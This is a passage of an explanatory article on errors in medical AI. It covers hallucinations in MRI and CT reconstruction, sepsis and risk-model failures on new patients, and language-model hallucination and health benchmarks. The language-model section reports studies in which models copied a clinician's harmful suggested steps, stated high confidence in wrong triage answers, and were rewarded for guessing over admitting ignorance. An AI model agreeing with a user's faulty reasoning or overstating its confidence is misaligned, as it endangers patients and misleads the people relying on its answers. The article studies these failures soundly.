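The search failed on real MRI data. Iagaru and colleagues took more than 16,500 brain images from fastMRI, a public collection of scans for testing reconstruction methods. Even the most similar pairs had measurements that differed by more than noise could explain, because a brain image has so many pixels that a set of this size contains no near-duplicates.

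They therefore built the second image by hand:

1. Take a detail, such as a cyst, from another patient's scan.
2. Remove the part of it that the scanner would register, leaving only the part in the kernel.
3. Blend the remainder into the patient's image.
4. Ask a person whether the result still looks realistic.

If the detail still looks like anatomy after step 2, the measurements cannot rule out the altered image, so the detail could be missing from the reconstruction, or falsely present if the steps are run in reverse. If it no longer looks like anatomy, the measurements constrain it, and the radiologist has reason to trust the reconstruction at that spot. The procedure works only if f is known and linear.

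In simulated scans accelerated eightfold, Iagaru and colleagues could add or remove blood vessels, replace a ventricle (one of the brain's fluid-filled spaces) and insert a pineal cyst. The images remained realistic, and the changes left no trace in the reconstructions made by a U-Net, a standard reconstruction network. But when they removed the part of a larger mass that the scanner would register, the mass looked considerably different, so a method whose images match the measurements could not have invented that mass from them. They also made 2,000 image pairs automatically by swapping ventricles and kept 1,686 after quality checks. For each pair, the larger of the network's two errors was usually well above half the distance between the images, though of the same order of magnitude.

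However, the inserted cyst had its visible part removed. A real cyst would normally leave some trace in the measurements, and the experiment does not establish how often real cysts disappear. For simplicity, the test also simulated a scanner with a single receiving coil, while clinical scanners use several, which gives the reconstruction more information. Most commercial products also use less than the test's eightfold acceleration, usually between twofold and fourfold, where false lesions are probably much less common.

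### Provoking false details on purpose

By 2020, experiments had shown that invisibly small changes to the measurements could produce large artefacts in images rebuilt by neural networks. Buğday and colleagues later tested whether they could make networks of current design add a particular detail that was not there.

The researchers chose a short white line to add in the centre of the image. A program then searched for a tiny change to the raw measurements that would make the network draw the line without changing the rest of the image. They applied this to knee and brain scans from fastMRI, using a U-Net and a more complex network, VarNet, which repeatedly compares its image with the measurements.

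The search nearly always succeeded. Its effect was measured by structural similarity, a score that equals 1 for identical images. Simple images made directly from the original and the altered measurements had an average score of 1.00 when rounded, so the change was invisible. After reconstruction by the U-Net, the average fell to 0.68 for brain scans, but with VarNet it fell only to 0.98, which suggests that comparing the image with the measurements limits the damage elsewhere in the image.

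Buğday and colleagues also tried to detect the false lines with structural similarity and two other common quality scores. The scores for good and hallucinated reconstructions overlapped almost completely because a short line occupies very little of the image. Developers who rely on these scores could therefore miss such errors.

Their experiment does not support their conclusion that hallucinations can easily arise in practice from noise alone. The program used knowledge of the network to calculate each change over 150 rounds of adjustment, and random noise of the same size would be extraordinarily unlikely to match it. Other researchers also disagree about which methods are fragile. Buğday and colleagues cite one study in which specially designed changes also defeated the classical methods, and another in which networks resisted such changes. The test does show that the worst-case error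 of these networks is large, even for measurements indistinguishable from normal ones.

### Fewer errors can do more harm

Scans contained false features long before neural networks were used to rebuild them. Metal implants cause streaks in CT images, and a patient's movement causes ghosting in MRI. Radiologists learn to recognise these artefacts and discount them.

*Hallucinations in medical devices* (Granstedt, Kc and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), bases its definition on this difference. A hallucination is an error that is plausible to the user of the output. It is impactful if it makes the device perform worse at its task, and benign if it does not. An error that is obvious and traceable to a known fault of the device is not a hallucination, however serious it is. Because the definition depends on the user, the same false shadow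 might be a hallucination for a trainee and an obvious artefact for a specialist, and a program that reads the image may respond differently from both.

In one example, researchers reduced the resolution of an abdominal CT scan by a factor of four and had a neural network restore it. The full-resolution scan shows one continuous loop of bowel, but the restored image shows two, both with natural-looking walls, along with a feature resembling plaque. The error can be detected only by comparing the two images, and in normal use there would be no full-resolution scan to compare.

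Granstedt and colleagues conclude that a learned method could lead to worse outcomes for patients even if it makes fewer serious errors than the method it replaces. Suppose, for illustration, that a conventional method produces ten serious errors in 1,000 scans and radiologists recognise nine of them, so one reaches a patient. If a learned method produces only four but radiologists recognise just one, three reach patients. The arithmetic is sound, but Granstedt and colleagues support the argument with a mock diagram, not measured rates. It also depends on how often radiologists notice plausible errors, which researchers have to measure separately.

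The most extreme case Granstedt and colleagues discuss is a network that converts one type of scan into another. Positron emission tomography (PET) shows where the body takes up a radioactive tracer, and CT shows how strongly tissues absorb X-rays. The physics is so different that a PET scan does not determine the CT scan of the same patient. They say users must expect hallucinations in such images and advise against using generative models for this purpose.

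### Counting false details

Two of these researchers and two FDA colleagues have developed a way to find hallucinations automatically. Kc, Zeng and colleagues (2026) describe it in *sFRC for assessing hallucinations in medical image restoration*, which does not represent the agency's policy. The method requires a reference image made from a full set of measurements. It divides both images into small patches and compares each pair using a quantity called Fourier ring correlation:

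FRC(q) = Σ A·B* / √(Σ|A|² × Σ|B|²)

A and B are the strengths of the wave patterns that make up the two patches, the asterisk marks the complex conjugate, and each sum covers all patterns of roughly the same fineness q. The result is close to 1 when the patches agree at that level of detail. It normally falls as q rises, because noise dominates the finest patterns in any scan. If it falls below a cut-off at a level of detail that the method should have recovered, the program flags the patch. Developers set the cut-off using examples of hallucinations identified by experts or by a theoretical calculation.

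Kc and colleagues first tested networks that sharpen CT images. They trained one on six patients' scans and applied it to 188 images from another patient (12,032 patches in total). The program flagged 451 patches (3.7%) when the images had the same smooth processing as the training data, and 787 (6.5%) when they had a sharper type of processing that was not in the training data. In one flagged patch, the network had made fatty tissue look like air. Radiologists check carefully for small amounts of air in unexpected places, so an error like this could mislead them.

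A second, more advanced network scored better than the first on the usual measures of image quality, but the program flagged more of its patches (502 and 901). Kc and colleagues leave open whether the second network hallucinated more or only caused more false alarms.

They also examined MRI scans of four children's brains, 196 patches in all. The U-Net in this test had learned from scans of adults.

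| Reconstruction method | Share of measurements used | Patches flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Direct calculation | Nearly all | 2 |
| Direct calculation | One half | 22 |
| Direct calculation | One third | 60 |
| U-Net | One third | 43 |
| Total variation | One third | 42 |

The network's count was almost the same as that of total variation, which involves no learning. This agrees with the kernel argument, in which the errors come from the missing measurements and not from neural networks as such. But four scans are too few to rank the two methods, and Kc and colleagues tuned the cut-off separately for each.

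The counts also do not exactly match the FDA researchers' own definition of a hallucination, because the program measures disagreement with the reference and cannot judge plausibility. It flagged 37% of patches in smooth CT images that had simply been enlarged, without any network, presumably mostly because of blur, which any radiologist can see. Kc and colleagues acknowledge that conventional artefacts cause the program to flag most patches, and they recommend other measures for those artefacts.

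Changing the cut-off also changes the count. On a CT scan that a more sophisticated method had rebuilt from only 36 X-ray views, the program flagged nothing at one setting. At a stricter setting with smaller patches, it flagged several regions, and a comparison with the full scan, made in consultation with a medical officer, confirmed errors in the bowel and the loss of a boundary between muscles. The program also misses some errors, though on the abdominal CT it often caught them in neighbouring slices. Because it needs a full scan for comparison, which a patient who has had only the fast scan lacks, it is best suited to testing a product before hospitals buy it.

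### Results with patients

Clinical evidence is more favourable than the theory might suggest. Deep Resolve Boost, a commercial network from Siemens Healthineers, rebuilds images from shortened MRI scans. In *Enhancing Hippocampal Subfield Visualization Through Deep Learning Reconstructed MRI Scans*, it cut the time for one detailed brain sequence from 3 minutes 51 seconds to 2 minutes 37 seconds. An MRI examination is made up of several sequences, or series of images, so the time saved adds up. In *Deep Learning HASTE for Upper Abdominal MRI*, 166 patients had both a conventional scan and a fast one rebuilt by a network. Three readers rated the fast scans higher for overall quality and found fewer artefacts in them.

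Readers who rate the quality of a scan judge how it looks, and a hallucination by definition looks fine, so a good rating does not rule one out. Debbie LaBrie, director of MRI operations at UCLA Radiology (2025), calls learned reconstruction "a win-win" because it speeds up scans without the usual loss of image quality, which may well be true of how the images look. In *Quantification of edge-enhancing effects using accelerated deep learning reconstructed orbital MRI sequences*, two readers generally found images of the eye socket sharper after learned reconstruction, but they were no more confident about detecting disease.

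Studies that test whether readers find more real lesions are more informative. Asari, Yasaka and colleagues (2025) report in *Super-resolution deep learning reconstruction improves brain MRI quality and detection of metastases* that a network that increases resolution helped three readers find tumours that had spread to the brain. The study covered 47 patients and compared two learned methods, so it does not show how either compares with conventional reconstruction. Most published studies of commercial products rate the image as a whole, and only a minority clearly test whether the reconstruction preserves small lesions.

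Hakim and colleagues looked for new errors in a clinical study that compared accelerated brain scans made with Deep Resolve Boost to standard scans of the same kind. According to the results quoted by Iagaru and colleagues, quality was good or fair in 94.5% of the accelerated sequences, and as good as or better than the standard scan in 95.7%. But 84.8% of the accelerated sequences contained new artefacts, commonly in the brainstem and deep grey matter, and existing artefacts were more pronounced in 27.3%. The outlines of the hippocampus, brainstem and cerebellum were also less clear.

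The figure of 84.8% counts every new artefact, including those a radiologist would dismiss at a glance, so it is not a rate of false lesions. It therefore does not establish Iagaru and colleagues' claim that hallucinations in MRI are not rare. The accelerated scans also used fewer measurements than the standard ones, as well as a different reconstruction, so the network may not have caused all of the new artefacts. Even so, largely the same images received good marks for quality and contained new errors, so good marks are not evidence that errors are absent.

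Two patients in the study had new artefacts in the temporal lobes that could have been mistaken for disease. Other sequences from the same examinations, including detailed three-dimensional images, showed no lesions there. Comparing sequences gives the radiologist information that the network did not have when it rebuilt the suspicious image. This is possible only if the examination includes another sequence that shows the same tissue, so a hospital that drops sequences to shorten its examinations loses some of that protection.

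## Risk scores and image classifiers that fail on new patients

A radiologist who doubts one MRI sequence can look at another, but a risk score is a single number, so its users have little to judge it by except the model's results in earlier tests. A model can pass those tests and still fail elsewhere. It may rely on a cue that works only in its training data, or the patients or records may change. Training may also have produced an arbitrary one of several equally accurate models, and the estimates for individuals may depend on which patients happened to be in the sample.

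### Cues that work only in the training data

In the 1990s, researchers built models to estimate which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. One of these models learned that asthma lowers the risk of death (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015, *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*). The data did contain this pattern. Doctors knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and these patients died less often than other pneumonia patients.

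A test set from the same hospitals would not expose the problem. In an invented example, 10% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Only 5% of those with asthma die, because they all receive intensive care, and 20% would die without it. A model trained on these records estimates the asthma patients' risk at 5%, which matches the death rate in the test set because the asthma patients there also received intensive care. If the hospital then uses the model to send low-risk patients home, the risk for those with asthma rises to 20%.

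The researchers noticed the asthma rule because that model consisted of rules a person could read. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but they decided not to use it on patients because it might have learned the same rule, or similar ones, without anyone being able to tell.

Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes another. A network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around the lesions they judged cancerous. A doctor may have based that judgement on information missing from the photograph, so a network that ignored the ink would have done worse on the test set. But a clinic would want the network's opinion before any doctor had marked the lesion.

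In both cases the shortcut improves the test score, so developers who choose the model with the best score will tend to keep the shortcut. They can remove it only if someone recognises it, and even then it may remain in another form. If they deleted asthma from the records, for example, prescriptions for inhalers would still suggest which patients have it.

### When the patients or the records change

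A model without any shortcut can still fail through distribution shift. Let x stand for a patient's data and y for the outcome. The test result describes the model's average error under one joint distribution of the two:

P(x, y) = P(x) × P(y | x)

P(x) is how common each kind of patient is, and P(y | x) is how often patients with the data x have the outcome. Suppose a model misclassifies 2% of mild cases and 20% of severe ones. Its error rate is 3.8% in a hospital where one case in ten is severe, and 11% in a hospital where half are. Only P(x) differs between the two hospitals. A new scanner can also change P(x) by producing images unlike any in the training set.

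A new coding practice, a new treatment or a new strain of a disease can change P(y | x). Then even the best possible rule for the old data may be wrong for new patients.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. More than half of US hospitals and health systems use software from Epic Systems, which in 2018 released a model to predict sepsis. The Epic Sepsis Model is a regression, not a neural network. It scores each patient every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a set threshold. Epic based it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. The company reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals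 adopted the model.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on the records of 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's health system, covering 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of those stays. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%), of which only about 12% involved sepsis, and it missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases (67%). Of the 843 cases it caught, only 183 were patients who had not received antibiotics in time, or about one for every 38 stays flagged.

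Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures comes from different definitions of sepsis and its onset. Karandeep Singh, who worked on the Michigan study, explains the difference in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an article from the university's health policy institute. Epic identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which vary between hospitals, and dated onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the official US ones and discarded scores that came after a clinician had acted. Singh adds that Epic's analysis was not wrong, given its definition.

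The model also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors order antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so the order can work as a shortcut, much as the ink did. The fall in AUC therefore combines the effects of different patients, a different definition of sepsis and the loss of this cue, which can't be separated using this study. The result is discouraging whatever the cause, because hospitals buy the model to find patients their doctors have missed.

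In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) cite external AUCs for the first version of the sepsis model ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

### The second version

Epic released a new version in 2022. It combines many small decision trees, and hospitals can tune it on their own past patients. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

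Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the updated version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 patient encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it. Epic had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from its own tests at three sites. The independent results were similar or better, while the original version had AUCs of only 0.65 to 0.84 on the same patients.

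| Health system | Sepsis cases that began in the emergency department | AUC | Threshold that catches 60% of cases | Flagged patients who developed sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 39% | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 44% | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 72% | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 60% | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

A hospital can't simply copy another's threshold. Michigan has to set its threshold as low as 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer if it adopted Emory's threshold of 37. The AUC was higher at the two systems where most cases began in the emergency department. Wong, Currey and colleagues suggest that sepsis is more complex and harder to predict when it develops later in a hospital stay, although four health systems are too few to rule out other explanations.

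The sensitivity of 60% also excludes patients who met the criteria for sepsis before the model could give a reliable score, which it can't do in the first hour unless a blood count is available. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. If they are counted as missed, the model caught about 42% of cases.

A model's measured accuracy also depends on how researchers count its predictions. Tuttle and colleagues ran the second version, without local tuning, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area and found an AUC of 0.86 when they counted one score per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else the highest in the whole stay. This method ignores any false alarms that sepsis patients set off earlier. Patients without sepsis also had little time to set off false alarms, because half of them left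 within five hours.

When the researchers instead tested hourly predictions of whether sepsis would follow within eight hours, the average AUC was 0.62, with about 24 false alerts for every true one. Wong, Currey and colleagues found AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85 for individual predictions over a 12-hour window. Local tuning may explain part of the difference, but the two teams also calculated their averages differently.

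### Schizophrenia trials

A model can fail when moved from one clinical trial to another, even though trials follow written protocols that might make the move easier than one between hospitals. *Illusory generalizability of clinical prediction models* (Chekroud et al., 2024) tested models on several independent trials of antipsychotic drugs for schizophrenia. The models predicted patients' outcomes with high accuracy within the trial that supplied the training data, but did no better than chance in the other trials. Pooling trials for training did not help the models predict outcomes in the trial left out.

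The pooled result shows that a model trained on data from many places can still fail elsewhere, even for a single disease and a single class of drugs. It doesn't show which differences between the trials were responsible. It also concerns treatment outcomes in psychiatry, which may be harder to predict than an eye disease is to diagnose from a photograph.

### Equally accurate models that disagree on new patients

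In the asthma and ink examples, the training data favoured the wrong rule, but sometimes several rules fit the data equally well. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on test patients from the same population as the training set.

A small invented example shows how this happens. Suppose a model has two inputs, a and b, which are always equal in the training data, and the correct output is a. The model computes:

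prediction = w × a + (1 − w) × b

Every value of w gives perfect predictions on the training set and on any test set like it. A patient at a new hospital has a = 2 and b = 0. The correct answer is 2. The model predicts 2 if w = 1, 1 if w = 0.5 and 0 if w = 0. The training data don't determine w, so its value depends on incidental choices such as the random weights at the start of training.

D'Amour and colleagues looked for this effect in a network that detects diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. They trained ten copies that differed only in the random starting weights for the last stage of training. They tested the copies on 3,712 images like those in the training data and on 287 images from a type of camera that the training data did not include. The copies' AUCs varied more on the unfamiliar camera, and the smaller number of images does not easily explain the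 full increase. Two copies were calibrated almost identically on each familiar type of camera but clearly differently on the new one. A clinic with the new camera would therefore get different risk estimates depending on which copy it received, and the developers could not have known from the original test which copy to send.

The researchers found a similar problem in networks that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, up to 48 hours ahead. The data came from 703,782 patients of the US Department of Veterans Affairs. Doctors diagnose the condition by measuring creatinine, a substance in the blood. Most patients get this test routinely in the morning, but staff order extra tests at other times for patients who need closer monitoring, so the timing of a test partly reflects how worried the staff are.

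The team trained 15 networks, three designs with five random starts each, and all had similar accuracy on the ordinary test set. They then shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis. Accuracy fell, and the networks differed more from one another. Two networks that differed only in their random start changed their decisions mostly at different points in patients' records.

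The experiment shows that the networks relied on staff routines to different degrees. It does not measure how much accuracy a real hospital would lose, because these alterations were artificial and kidney function does vary somewhat with the time of day. In a preliminary experiment, a network trained without the time of day did just as well on the ordinary test. Developers could therefore have removed that cue without lowering their test score, but removing the ink would have lowered it.

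The results of a test on a new camera or at a new hospital therefore apply only to the particular network tested. If developers retrain it with the same data and program, its ordinary test score may stay the same while its behaviour on unfamiliar patients changes. They can choose among equally accurate networks by adding a requirement, such as stable accuracy across cameras, but they first have to know which requirement matters.

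### Estimates that depend on the sample

Even when the hospital, patients and method all stay the same, one patient's estimate can depend heavily on who else was in the training data. The 59,400 ovarian cancer models described earlier differed in method and source hospital as well as in their samples. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, isolate the effect of the sample with a procedure called bootstrapping:

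1. Build a model from the n patients in the dataset and record its estimate for each of them.
2. Draw n patients at random from the same dataset, putting each one back before drawing the next, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
3. Build a new model from this sample in exactly the same way.
4. Use the new model to estimate the risk of every patient in the original dataset.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 at least 200 times and compare the estimates for each patient.

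If p is a patient's original estimate and p₁ to p_B are the estimates from B new models, the patient's instability is the average distance between them:

(|p₁ − p| + |p₂ − p| + … + |p_B − p|) / B

Riley, Pate and colleagues (2023), in *Clinical prediction models and the multiverse of madness*, applied the procedure to a regression that estimates the risk of death within 30 days of a heart attack. When they built it from only 500 patients, of whom 35 died, its AUC was 0.82. The AUC varied little across the refitted models, with 95% of the values between 0.77 and 0.82, but a patient whose original estimate was 20% received estimates from about 0% to 80%. With the full dataset of 40,830 patients, the range for such a patient was only 15% to 25%.

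An invented example with six patients shows how two models built from different samples of the same population can have the same AUC but give one patient completely different estimates.

| Patient | Outcome | Estimate from model 1 | Estimate from model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Died | 60% | 10% |
| B | Died | 40% | 45% |
| C | Died | 10% | 55% |
| D | Survived | 20% | 20% |
| E | Survived | 5% | 6% |
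| F | Survived | 4% | 3% |

There are nine ways to pair a patient who died with one who survived. Each model ranks the patient who died as higher risk in eight of these pairs, so both have an AUC of 8/9, or 0.89. Their average estimates are also equal, at about 23%. If doctors treat everyone whose estimated risk is above 15%, both models lead them to treat two of the three patients who would otherwise die, but only the first leads them to treat patient A.

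More data reduces this instability, though the amount needed can be large. For a similar heart attack model, Riley and Collins calculated that at least 752 patients were recommended. Even with that many, a patient with an original estimate of 40% had refitted estimates mostly between 20% and 60%. Stability also depends on the method. When they built a random forest, which averages many decision trees, using the software's default settings, a patient with an estimate of 10% could receive anything from 0 to 50% after refitting. Limiting the depth of the trees made the estimates much more stable.

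Like Barreñada and colleagues, Riley and colleagues accept that an unstable model can still benefit a population. They point out that an estimated risk ranging from 30% to 100% may not matter to a patient if doctors would treat at 10% anyway. But stable estimates can still be wrong. With enough pneumonia records, almost every resampled model would learn that asthma lowers the risk of death, because the pattern is in the data.

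### A model that held up elsewhere

Sepsis Watch, a neural network developed at Duke University in North Carolina, did well in another state several years after its training data ended. Its developers trained it on records from Duke's hospital from October 2014 to December 2015. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, tested it on 205,005 visits to four emergency departments in Ohio in 2020 and 2021. The AUC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960, even though the test period included the COVID-19 pandemic.

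Details in the study's preprint, *Evaluating the Portability of SepsisWatch* by Valan, Prakash and colleagues, may help explain the contrast with Epic's first version. The researchers defined sepsis by signs of inflammation, an order for a blood culture and evidence of organ damage, all within set periods, and not by billing codes. They also followed only emergency patients, for at most 36 hours, which made the task narrower. Emergency departments see many people with minor problems, whom a model can easily rank below the seriously ill, and Epic's second version also did best where most sepsis began in the emergency department. That version was also developed with a clinical definition of sepsis, so a better definition may account for some of the improvement in both models.

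The definition still depends partly on doctors' suspicions, since a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone orders a blood culture. Most of the researchers work at Duke, and they did not compare Sepsis Watch with Epic's model on the same patients. Despite the high AUC, only 16% to 24% of alerts were correct at thresholds that caught 60% of cases. The study of Epic's second version found about the same rate, with 13% to 26% of flagged patients developing sepsis.

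*Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression*, a 2026 review of sepsis treatment, describes results like those of Sepsis Watch as still uncommon. Valan and colleagues themselves write that they do not know how well the model would work outside North Carolina and Ohio.

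## Medical answers from language models

A hospital can compare a sepsis score with what later happens to the patient. A chatbot's answer is harder to check, because it may contain a dozen statements, some right and some wrong, and may omit something the patient needed to know. The language model behind the chatbot is also an approximator, but it is not trained to approximate the truth about a patient.

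### What language models approximate

Developers train a language model in two stages. In the first, called pretraining, they fit the model to the distribution of text, meaning how likely each sequence of words is in an enormous collection of writing. If p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x, training makes the average of −ln p̂(x) small. This average is the cross-entropy loss, which a pneumonia classifier can also use. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, call the pretrained model a base model.

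Suppose that 70% of the texts describing a certain rash with fever go on to name measles, and 30% name a drug reaction. A base model that predicted text perfectly would then name measles 70% of the time. That rate is correct for the texts, but they describe other people, and a patient with the rash has one illness or the other. The rate may also differ from the share of such patients who have measles, because doctors write more about some diseases than others.

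In the second stage, post-training, people or automatic graders rate the model's answers, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Raters who know medicine will mark down many false statements, so this stage can make the answers more accurate. But raters can reward only what looks right to them. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, so an invented answer can be rated higher than an admission of ignorance. Even an expert rater sees only the written question, so if a patient forgot to mention taking a blood thinner, an answer that deserves full marks could still be dangerous.

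Raters also tend to prefer answers that agree with them, as *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) notes. Agreement can do harm when the user is mistaken. In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), researchers gave 21 models cases that included a clinician's faulty reasoning, and the models copied harmful steps the clinician had suggested. Asking each model about a case several times and keeping only the steps that appeared in most of its answers reduced the problem. For 10 of the 21 models, this removed every copied step that could cause death. The experiment does not establish that ratings caused the copying, because a model trained only to continue text would also tend to build on whatever its prompt contains.

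### A proof that every model errs somewhere

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, asked whether enough training could remove every error. They count any wrong output as a hallucination, plausible or not. They imagine a function f that gives the one correct answer to every question, and a training method that shows the model correct answers one at a time. In simplified form, their proof constructs an f that defeats the method:

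1. Put all possible questions in a list: s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on.
2. Find out how the untrained model would answer s₀, and choose a different answer as f(s₀).
3. Train the model on f(s₀), find out how it would now answer s₁, and choose a different answer as f(s₁).
4. Continue in this way through the whole list.

The model is wrong about the next question on the list no matter how long it trains. A slightly more elaborate f makes it wrong about infinitely many questions at every stage.

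The proof covers any computer program that learns from examples, so it applies to every network design. But it constructs f to contradict one particular model, and nobody has shown that medical facts follow such a pattern. A model can also have infinitely many questions it gets wrong and still make errors very rarely. If half of all users ask s₀, a quarter ask s₁, an eighth ask s₂ and so on, a model that is wrong about every question from s₂₀ onwards makes about one error per million questions. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) makes a similar argument in response to the theorem.

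Xu and colleagues conclude that language models without outside aids, such as a knowledge base or human control, cannot make safety-critical decisions automatically. The theorem is too weak to support this because it does not give an error rate. They also acknowledge two exceptions. The theorem does not apply to a model that gets information about f another way, such as by searching a database, and a model can avoid hallucinating by never answering.

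### Why true text can still produce false answers

Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, quantify the error rate. They show that a base model will produce errors even when its training text contains none.

Their proof turns the model into a true-or-false classifier. The model gives every statement a probability, so we can label a statement "true" if its probability is above a certain threshold and "false" otherwise. We then test these labels on a mixture of half true statements and half plausible false ones. The theorem links the two kinds of error:

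share of false statements produced ≥ 2 × share of statements mislabelled − V/E − δ

V is the number of true statements and E the number of plausible false ones, so V/E is small when the false ones far outnumber the true ones. The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because otherwise the developers could lower the loss just by rescaling the model's probabilities.

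Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's, so the classifier does badly on any birthday missing from the training text. For such facts, the share of false answers is at least roughly equal to the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. Kalai and Vempala proved a simpler version of this result in 2024. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who estimated the chance of meeting something new from the share of things seen once. If 20% of a birdwatcher's sightings are of species seen only once, the next bird has about a 20% chance of being a new species.

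The full bound also subtracts some corrections. With N training examples and 364 wrong dates for each person, it is:

share of false answers ≥ share of facts seen once − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If 20% of the facts appear once and N, the number of examples, is 100 million, the bound is about 18%, less δ. With only a million examples, the bound falls to about 8% because the corrections are larger.

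A drug interaction described in a single case report resembles such a birthday. Most medical knowledge does not, because it has patterns that a model can learn. A drug's side effects, for example, are often similar to those of related drugs. The bound also applies only to base models, while patients and doctors use models that have been through post-training.

### Rewards for guessing

Kalai and colleagues reject the claim that hallucinations are inevitable. A program could answer a fixed set of questions from a database, use a calculator for sums, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. It would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful than a chatbot.

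"Why Language Models Hallucinate" argues that standard tests discourage developers from building models that say "I don't know". Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of being right would score 0.3 points on average by guessing and none by abstaining, so guessing is the better strategy whenever it has any chance of being right. Of the ten popular tests examined in the paper, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave only partial credit.

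Their remedy is to state a confidence target t in the question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. These are the same odds that set the penalty for a false positive in net benefit. A model with probability c of being right then expects:

c − (1 − c) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive only if c, the probability that the answer is right, is greater than the target t. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points. A model that is 60% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 points and should abstain, while one that is 95% likely to be right has an expected score of 0.5 points and should answer.

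A model can follow this rule only if it has a usable measure of how likely it is to be right. Kalai and colleagues reproduce a comparison in which GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining but less so after post-training. Asking a chatbot how sure it is can be useless. In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots judged how urgently the people in 112 written cases needed help. They reported high confidence in all 23 answers that rated an emergency as less urgent, but also in 95.6% of answers overall, so a user could not have identified the mistakes from the stated confidence.

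### A good average and a bad answer to the same question

The published HealthBench, NOHARM and triage results come from models released up to about mid-2026, all of which have successors. The results don't cover Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models in December 2026, which may well do better.

*Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) describes HealthBench, a test of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI developed with 262 physicians from 60 countries. Physicians wrote the criteria for a good answer to each conversation, and another language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The usual score is an average, which can hide occasional poor answers. For a second measure, worst-at-k, testers put each question to the model k times, keep the lowest score, and average these scores over all questions.

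Suppose a model answers every question ten times. On half the questions, all ten answers score 60. On the other half, nine answers score 64 and one scores 24.

| | First half of the questions | Second half | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores of the ten answers | 60 every time | 64 nine times, 24 once | |
| Average score | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| Worst of ten | 60 | 24 | 42 |

Although the average is 60 on every question, a patient who asks once has a 5% chance of getting the answer that scores 24. The worst-of-ten score reveals such answers, but it does not bound the error, since an eleventh answer could be worse.

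The real figures are similar. OpenAI reported an average score of 59.8 for o3, a model from April 2025, up from 32.0 for the older GPT-4o. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* reports that scores drop by a third from average to worst case, which would take o3 from about 60 to about 40. In *A Novel Evaluation Benchmark for Medical LLMs*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to six models from 2025 on their own test. Scores fell by between one third and two thirds when they kept only the worst of ten answers. Several of these researchers work for the company that makes the top-scoring model, although that hardly explains why all six models' scores fell.

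Newer models score higher on average, but they may not be more consistent on health questions. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models released between May 2025 and March 2026 five times on each task. The newer models were more reliable over repeated runs on every benchmark except HealthBench, which tests answers to health questions. In *PhysicianBench* (2026), which tests models on tasks in electronic health records, GPT-5.5 completed 46.3% of tasks on a single try but fewer than a third in all three runs.

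Models with similar average scores can also differ widely in how often their answers are unsafe. On the women's health questions of *WHBench* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 67.1 and GPT-5.4 66.8, but 27.0% of Sonnet's answers contained an unsafe statement or omission, compared with 47.5% of GPT-5.4's.

### Answers that change with irrelevant details

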